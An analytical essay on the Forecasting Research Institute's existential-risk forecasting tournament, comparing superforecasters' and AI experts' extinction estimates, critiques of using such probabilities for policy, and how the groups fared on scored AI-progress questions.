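The reader who blamed the switch to odds often saw people cite the median AI expert as a reason to take AI risk seriously, and wondered whether the same expert would have said 1 in 50,000 if asked for odds. This complaint differs from the one about the earlier estimates in FRI's background material, because it would apply even if participants had never seen those estimates.

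The FRI employee who expected a smaller effect in the tournament also argued that superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities than the public is. The reader agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect could still be enormous. To use invented numbers, switching to odds might cut the superforecasters' estimates by a factor of a thousand and the experts' by ten thousand. The superforecasters would then have said about 1 in 260,000 and the experts about 1 in 330,000, and the gap between them would have almost disappeared.

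The tournament offers some evidence against so large an effect, because participants were willing to write very small percentages. For AI extinction by 2030, the median superforecaster gave 0.0001%, or one in a million, and the median AI expert gave 0.02%. They therefore probably meant the much higher numbers they gave for 2100. However, the public had also given a small percentage for 2030, 0.001%, and its estimate for 2100 still fell sharply when FRI asked for odds.

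The obvious test is to give experts and superforecasters both versions. In September 2024 Karger said that FRI might do this, but nobody seems to have published one since.

### "Feelings dressed up as numbers"

Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and his doctoral student Sayash Kapoor, made the most prominent case against both figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They called the XPT the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, but still thought governments should not base policy on its results. Karger commented on their draft.

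Their argument starts from a principle about government. If a state wants to restrict people's freedom, for example by banning companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. A forecaster's number is not a justification unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor described three ways to do that:

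- **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Nothing similar enough to AI extinction has ever happened. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species tell us little about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
- **Theory.** Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids by observing thousands of small impacts and extrapolating to bigger ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would raise enough dust to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of technological progress and government.
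- **Personal judgement.** A forecaster can ask for trust on the strength of a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor called the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They put the XPT's forecasts in the last category, and cited the wide spread of answers about AI extinction by 2100 within each group:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |
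| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

The AI experts' upper quartile is at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. The groups also overlap, since at least a quarter of the experts gave a lower number than the median superforecaster. The 3% cited as what the experts believe is the median of a very divided group.

The superforecasters' answers look even more divided in FRI's raw data, where the highest is 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. That ratio exaggerates the practical disagreement, because a government would treat one in a billion and one in a trillion alike. But the difference between 0.25% and 12% could easily change a decision.

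Narayanan and Kapoor also read the participants' written reasons and found speculation instead of the models they had hoped for. One idea was that an AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make its computers run faster. They concluded that the forecasters' hunches were no more credible than anyone else's. That goes a little too far, because some participants had relevant knowledge, such as how slowly personal computers affected productivity. But such knowledge isn't enough to determine whether the forecast should be 0.38% or 3%.

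### Would a longer track record help?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that even a very long record could not show who is good at judging tiny risks. They imagined a perfect forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and a second who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Under the Brier score, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts before we could be 95% sure that the perfect one would score better.

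The figure of a trillion questions depends on the two forecasters answering different questions, so that luck in the questions they get outweighs the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out. A rough calculation then gives about 80,000 questions, or about 800 if every question concerned an event with less than a 1% chance. A large research project could ask 800 questions, so this kind of exaggeration is hard to detect but not impossible.

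Karger's plan to test people on events such as lightning deaths could therefore answer part of the objection, since it might show which people, or which ways of asking, produce good estimates of small risks. It would not answer the complaint that AI extinction is unlike anything in the test, because someone could learn to judge the danger of lightning and bees accurately and still know nothing about whether an AI would attack the people who made it.

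### Does the objection apply equally to both groups?

The argument about justification counts against both figures, since neither the experts nor the superforecasters had past cases or a tested theory to draw on. Yet Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that anyone who wanted to use the numbers should prefer the superforecasters', citing research in which specialists had predicted events less well than trained forecasters. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of their essay, because if skill at predicting other events isn't evidence of skill at predicting AI extinction, it can't be a reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

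They also discussed only biases that might make forecasts of AI risk too high. They applied the selection argument to forecasters as well as AI researchers, because the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. They added that a common scoring rule gives an unlimited penalty for assigning 0% to something that then happens, which might encourage people with uncertain estimates to report the high end of their range.

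The point about scoring is doubtful. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report the average, about 0.5%, and doing so isn't a bias. The XPT also scored its long-run questions by how well participants predicted each other's answers, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged.

They left out reasons why forecasts might be too low, arguing that the people calling for restrictions relied on high estimates and had to defend them. This may be a fair rule for political debate, but it isn't evidence that 3% is too high. One reader replied that the uncertainty applied to their own position too, and asked how they could be confident that restricting AI development was likely to increase the risk. They could believe that a policy increases the risk without knowing how large the risk is, but they would also need evidence for that claim.

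Narayanan and Kapoor's idea of a low number was far below either group's forecast. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist while giving a 15% chance that AI would destroy humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor said this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a limit of about 0.015%. The Economist had called the median superforecaster "more optimistic" than the experts, but that forecaster's estimate was about 25 times this limit.

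### How forecasters replied

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus and previously at FRI, defended forecasting in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) but did not defend either of the XPT's medians. She argued that people who refuse to give numbers still make forecasts, but in vaguer language. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended policies that would help even if the risk was "negligible", a word that readers will interpret differently.

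They had also warned that the XPT might produce different numbers if FRI ran it again. Hickman thought this was an advantage, because changes in a forecast show how people are responding to events. Her example was a Metaculus question about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The forecast was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks, newspapers ran confident articles saying that Russia wouldn't invade.

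This is a good argument for forecasting wars, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not dispute, but a weaker one for forecasting AI extinction. The Ukraine question had an answer within weeks, and Metaculus's users could draw on many earlier invasions and military build-ups. A forecast that changes because troops are massing at a border is useful, but the public's estimate of AI extinction fell 600,000-fold because FRI changed the question.

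To show what numbers can add to a discussion, Hickman imagined a person who puts existential risk from AI at one in a million. This person sees a 1% chance that a cyberattack using AI will shut down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if that happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of reaching a risk of one in a thousand already amounts to one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The mistake partly supports Hickman's point, since nobody could have caught it if the person had only said "very unlikely". It also shows that even someone who works in forecasting can easily make mistakes with tiny probabilities.

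She was more persuasive in suggesting that policymakers could learn more from the warning signs that forecasters identify in these exercises than from the exact spread of their estimates. On that view, policymakers could use the XPT without deciding between the forecasts of 0.38% and 3%.

Doom Debates' podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024) gave a harsher reply. The host accused Kapoor of misunderstanding Bayesian epistemology, which treats a probability as a degree of belief that a person should revise as evidence comes in. But Narayanan and Kapoor had largely accepted that people can give probabilities for unique events; they objected to governments acting on them. Bayesian theory allows an AI expert to put the risk at 3%, but it doesn't explain why a government should act on that belief.

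### What the academic evaluators wanted

The Unjournal, an organisation that pays researchers to review papers in public, published two anonymous reviews of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) report, *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024). After the journal version came out, The Unjournal posted a comment on FRI's announcement. It said that some changes seemed to reflect the evaluators' advice, but that FRI had not adopted several major suggestions, including a request for more statistical measures and inference. The Unjournal had used the language model Claude to compare the versions. It acknowledged that Claude or the evaluators might have been wrong, and invited FRI to respond.

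More statistics would help readers judge how precisely FRI had measured each group's opinion, but not whether that opinion was right. Even if FRI had recruited ten thousand superforecasters and measured their median almost perfectly, they could all have been wrong. A commenter on the announcement was surprised that the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median on extinction from any cause was so narrow, with an upper end only twice its lower end. Another reader explained that the interval describes uncertainty about the median answer and leaves out each forecaster's own uncertainty.

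### What people did when they needed a number

One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum normally believed whatever the forecasters on Metaculus predicted. The writer wanted to do the same for existential risks, especially those outside AI, but concluded that none of the combined forecasts looked reliable. Another forum user used the XPT's forecasts together with a paper by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley on how much governments should spend to prevent catastrophes.

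Matt Clancy needed a number for his study of scientific progress. He ran his calculation with each group's forecasts, as Karger recommends, and got very different results. He had 3-in-4 confidence in the superforecasters, but weighting the forecasts accordingly still leaves the experts' figure dominant. Their answers implied a yearly extinction risk 143 times the superforecasters', so the weighted average is about 36 times the superforecasters' figure, and 98% of it comes from the experts, who he thought were probably wrong.

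Karger suggested that people building models like Clancy's should allow for more uncertainty, because the forecasts might reflect how FRI asked the questions as well as what participants believed. For AI, this would lower the estimate less than one might expect. A reader who gives even odds to the experts' 3% and the public's 1 in 30 million would still arrive at an average of 1.5%, about four times the superforecasters' 0.38%. To get down to 0.38%, the reader would have to be 87% sure that the public's figure was right.

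Narayanan and Kapoor wanted governments to avoid this kind of calculation. They warned that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify drastic measures such as halting AI development, although nobody could say where the 1% came from. They recommended policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. That resembles Karger's advice to check a decision against both groups' figures, but it is stricter, because a government would in effect have to act on the lowest estimate. It would have to reject any policy that has drawbacks and no benefit except preventing extinction, even one that would be justified at both 0.38% and 3%.

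## Did the first scored AI questions change the advice?

Nobody can yet check the XPT's forecasts of extinction by 2100, but the tournament also asked questions that could be settled within a few years, such as how much training AI systems would cost and how well they would score on mathematics tests. Scott Alexander began checking these forecasts in 2023, and FRI published a systematic study in September 2025. The experts did better than the superforecasters on the main AI questions, although both groups underestimated progress. Some commentators now put more trust in people who took AI seriously early, but FRI did not recommend either group's extinction forecast.

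### The cost of the largest training run

A training run is the computation that turns data into a working AI model, and its cost is a rough guide to how much effort companies are putting into AI. The median superforecaster expected the most expensive run by 2024 to cost $35 million, and the median expert $65 million. On Astral Codex Ten in July 2023, Alexander pointed to a leak suggesting that GPT-4 had cost $63 million to train. If the leak was right, the superforecasters' figure was already too low.

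Alexander thought the experts also looked better on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. The superforecasters had expected an AI to pass the XPT's version in 2060, while the experts had expected it in 2045. He thought GPT-4 was so close to passing that he expected an AI to succeed by the 2030s.

In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published in September 2024, Karger agreed about the training costs. He expected both groups' forecasts to be too low, with the superforecasters further off.

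The experts' lead was smaller than it looks, because their forecast of spending growth was nearly as cautious as the superforecasters'. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares both groups' answers with the figures Epoch used in its Direct Approach, a model of when AI could transform the economy. The last column of the table extends each growth rate over ten years.

| Source | Current spending | Yearly growth | Spending after ten years |
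|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million | 6.4% to 11% | $65 million to $99 million |
| Experts | $60 million | 5.7% to 19.5% | $104 million to $356 million |
| Epoch | $60 million | 34% to 91.4% | $1.1 billion to $40 billion |

The experts matched Epoch's starting figure, but even their highest growth rate gives less than a third of Epoch's lowest figure after ten years. The "experts" in this comparison also included people from other fields, because few AI specialists had answered the spending questions. That may be why their figure is $60 million here and $65 million in Karger's account. So the question counts against the superforecasters, but it isn't strong evidence that AI specialists understood how spending would grow.

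### What FRI found in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. They covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI. FRI summarised its study of them in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

FRI highlighted four AI results. Language models did better than most participants had expected on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). In July 2025, AI systems also reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. FRI calculated how much probability each group had given to what happened:

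| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

A forecaster who is unsure what score an AI system will reach has to divide 100% probability among the possible scores. The table shows how much each group had placed on the actual result. A low figure is not necessarily a mistake, because even a good forecaster can't put much on any one result when many are possible. One surprise doesn't prove a forecaster wrong either, since events rated at 2.3% should happen about once in every 43 tries, and the Olympiad gold could have been one of them.

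The comparison between the groups is more informative. By Bayes' rule, a reader who at first thought the two groups equally likely to be the better guide to AI progress should favour the experts by 3.7 to 1 after the Olympiad result alone. Multiplying the ratios for all four results gives about 65 to 1, but that is too high because the results weren't independent. The same advances in language models helped with all of them. The right odds are somewhere between those two figures, probably much nearer the lower one.

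Other forecasters made the same mistake about MATH. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites an experiment in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. He found that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress. Some of the forecasts he scored came from the XPT, so his result is only partly independent of FRI's.

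### Why the groups still tied overall

Across all the resolved questions, experts forecasting in their own fields were about as accurate as the superforecasters. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The climate questions help explain how the experts could be more accurate on AI but not overall. Both groups expected clean technology to improve faster than it did, and the experts overestimated it by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

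The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The two fields had different experts, and a few questions can't establish a general habit. The AI specialists may have understood their field better than the superforecasters did, but the pattern suggests they may instead have expected fast progress out of enthusiasm for their subject and happened to be right.

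FRI also compared the participants with two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Individual forecasters beat neither rule, although superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of the educated public. In a LessWrong discussion of the tournament, one commenter had similarly suggested that extrapolating spending on computing, hardware prices and the known effects of scale would have been a stronger baseline for AI than the tournament's forecasts.

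The no-change rule's success doesn't make it useful for forecasting extinction. FRI explained that the rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen. The same rule would give human extinction a probability of zero every year, and every score it received would be perfect, because no one would be alive to score it if extinction happened.

The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. That is a mild reason to trust both extinction figures, 0.38% and 3%, which are also medians. But a median works well when some people guess too high and others too low. On AI progress, most people in both groups guessed too low, so taking the median could not correct the error.

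### Accuracy did not go with either view of the danger

FRI had hoped to use participants' short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts deserved more trust. But the correlations between participants' short-term accuracy and their forecasts of the long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI concluded that short-term accuracy had so far provided little evidence about which extinction forecasts were most credible.

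Karger had predicted this fairly well a year earlier. He told Rodriguez that he expected superforecasters to do better on some questions and experts on others, and that experts might have an advantage on AI questions because AI was changing quickly. He also expected a "muddy picture" of whether the more accurate people were more worried.

His reason was that FRI had already found similar median short-run forecasts among the third of participants most concerned about AI and the third least concerned. If worried and unworried people expect much the same of the next two years, events in those years can't show which group is right about 2100. The lack of a correlation therefore mostly means that these questions were a poor way to tell the two views of AI risk apart, not that the views are equally good.

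The overall scores could also have hidden a relationship between accuracy and extinction forecasts within one subject. Someone who forecast AI well and hydrogen prices badly would have an average score, so a better test for AI would compare forecasts of AI extinction with accuracy on the AI questions alone. Karger doubted that even this would show much, saying that experts who disagreed about training costs didn't disagree much about risk.

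The result weakens one argument for the superforecasters' figure. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts had given lower estimates of extinction, and Hadshar thought this was a reason to favour low estimates if those participants were also good at predicting events. In FRI's first scores for predicting events, the more accurate participants did not consistently give lower estimates, though people who are good at predicting others' forecasts might still be good at long-range forecasting.

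### How readers interpreted the scores

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) took the results as a reason to trust the experts more on AI progress, but not to trust either group more on extinction. It wrote in its blog post that participants had underestimated AI, "especially superforecasters". Its notice on the Effective Altruism Forum correctly reported that the groups were equally accurate overall and that both had underestimated AI, but didn't mention that the experts had done better on AI. Forum users had argued at length about the 2023 announcement, but nobody had commented on this notice by March 2026.

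Dylan Matthews, who had covered FRI's follow-up study in 2024, wrote about the new results in Vox's *A tournament tried to test how well experts could forecast AI progress* (2025), whose headline continued, "They were all wrong." He began with two well-informed people who had recently changed their minds in opposite directions. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI benchmark and is known for deflating hype, now expected human-level AI sooner. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had become more pessimistic that AI systems would soon learn on the job as people do. Matthews asked how someone who knew less than either could tell who was right, and called FRI's work one of the most promising approaches to this problem.

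The headline encourages readers to trust both groups less, and it is too harsh on the experts. They had given the QuALITY result a 43.5% chance, which is hardly a failure, and on average they had assigned the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters had. "All wrong" also doesn't tell readers that the forecasters had expected too little of AI, and a reader used to complaints about hype could easily assume the opposite.

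By 2026 Matthews, who had left journalism for Open Philanthropy (since renamed), had a firmer view of whom to trust. After attending an effective altruism conference in 2015, he had written an article for Vox worrying that speculation about AI was distracting the movement from helping the poor. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he considered that a bad mistake and wrote that he trusted the people who had predicted powerful AI and its dangers a decade earlier "much, much more".

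Matthews relied partly on recent forecasts. He praised the predictions about AI in 2025 that Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, both from that community, had made at the end of 2024, though they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn, which was their main error. He also cited Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 report *Situational Awareness*, which struck many readers as extreme. *Situational Awareness* projected $520 billion of investment in AI infrastructure for 2026, and Matthews thought the true figure would be $650 billion to $700 billion.

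This is a good reason to listen to the people Matthews named, but it is limited evidence about the wider community. He chose his examples after seeing which predictions had come true, and he acknowledged that the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, had a much worse record. Forecasting AI one year ahead may also be easier than forecasting it two or three years ahead, as the XPT did. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers to a survey were mostly close. Respondents expected a score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 percentage points too low.

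Matthews did not mention the XPT in the essay, and following his advice doesn't mean adopting its experts' 3% forecast. Fewer than half of those experts had ever been to an effective altruism meetup. Matthews also said that his mistake in 2015 was dismissing the possibility that AI would matter enormously, not failing to share the community's exact views on the dangers, which its members disagreed about anyway. That is a reason to put more trust in people who worried early, but it doesn't establish how worried to be.

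Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored groups against 18 months of AI progress and ranked them in the same order as FRI had. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, while AI experts had done better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Todd said he had expected too little too. The leaders of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic, and he thought readers would have done well to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

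Todd ranks company leaders first, experts second and superforecasters third, but only as guides to the speed of progress. Leaders who promise rapid progress also have products to sell and investors to please, and their promises would have looked much worse if progress had stalled.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* was more cautious and did not choose between the groups. It called the use of track records for long-range questions an open problem, and recommended frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate scores for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Those tournaments would show more quickly who understands AI progress, but they would help forecast extinction only if researchers also found early results that predict later ones, which the review listed as a separate task.

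### Does faster progress mean greater danger?

People who underestimated AI progress did not necessarily underestimate the risk of extinction. In 2023, Alexander had doubted a version of the argument linking the two errors, because most participants already expected AGI by 2100. If they were wrong only about when it would arrive, correcting that should not change their extinction forecasts much.

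The superforecasters' median forecast was a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2100. As a rough estimate, if the danger rises in proportion to that chance, certainty about AGI would raise their extinction forecast from 0.38% to about 0.5%. When FRI later asked both groups to assume AGI by 2070, their medians were 1% and 6%, so agreement about timing would have left most of the gap.

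AGI arriving well before 2070 might matter more, because it would leave less time to prepare and more years in which something could go wrong. Suppose AGI arrives in 2060 and brings a steady yearly danger that adds up to 1% by 2100. If it arrives in 2030, the same yearly danger lasts 70 years instead of 40 and adds up to about 1.75%. That is more than four times the superforecasters' original figure but still well below the experts' 3%. To go higher, a superforecaster would also have to believe that a rushed arrival makes each year more dangerous, which is plausible but isn't shown by test scores.

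The errors matter more for some participants than for others. McCluskey had met many superforecasters who thought recent progress was hype, and anyone whose low forecast depended on that belief should now raise that forecast. But other sceptics thought that new technology spreads slowly, that governments would regulate dangerous systems, or that killing everyone would be extremely hard. The scored questions, including the one about an AI winning a mathematics medal, didn't test any of these beliefs.

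Even the two groups' disagreement about AI's abilities was only partly about benchmark scores. In a passage that Alexander quoted on Astral Codex Ten, McCluskey noted that their forecasts for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY in 2030 were very similar. He inferred that they disagreed about what high scores would mean. One person might see them as a sign of growing general intelligence, and another as the result of training a system for a narrow task. Someone with the second view can be badly wrong about how soon systems will reach those scores and still see little reason to fear the systems that do.

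A reader might instead treat the AI results as evidence about which group to trust. Applying Clancy's odds of 3 to 1 in favour of the superforecasters to AI gives an average extinction risk of about 1%. If the reader then counts the AI results as 2.5 to 1 in favour of the experts, the average rises to about 1.6%. Counting them as 65 to 1 would raise it only to 2.9%, because the average can't exceed the experts' forecast of 3%. Both adjustments assume that a group is as likely to be better at predicting extinction as it is to be better at predicting test scores, and FRI's near-zero correlations don't support that.

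The true risk could still be higher than 3%. Since both groups underestimated AI progress, they may have underestimated its dangers too. The scores don't prove this, but they are a reason for everyone to be less certain, and greater uncertainty tends to raise a very low estimate. Suppose a superforecaster now sees a 50% chance that 0.38% is right, a 25% chance that it is ten times too low, and a 25% chance that it is ten times too high. The average is about 1.15%, three times the original estimate, even though the superforecaster considers the two errors equally likely. The size of the increase depends on how large an error the superforecaster allows for.

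More of the XPT's questions will have answers in 2030, and some are closer to what the groups disagreed about. The Forecasting Research Institute will look at how many people in rich countries have or want jobs, how much US companies spend on computer research, and how much of the US economy is software and information services. These figures should help show whether society is absorbing AI as slowly as the superforecasters expected.

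Another question is whether Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, much more than any of the four results from 2025. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't. FRI also plans to check whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views on extinction from those who don't.
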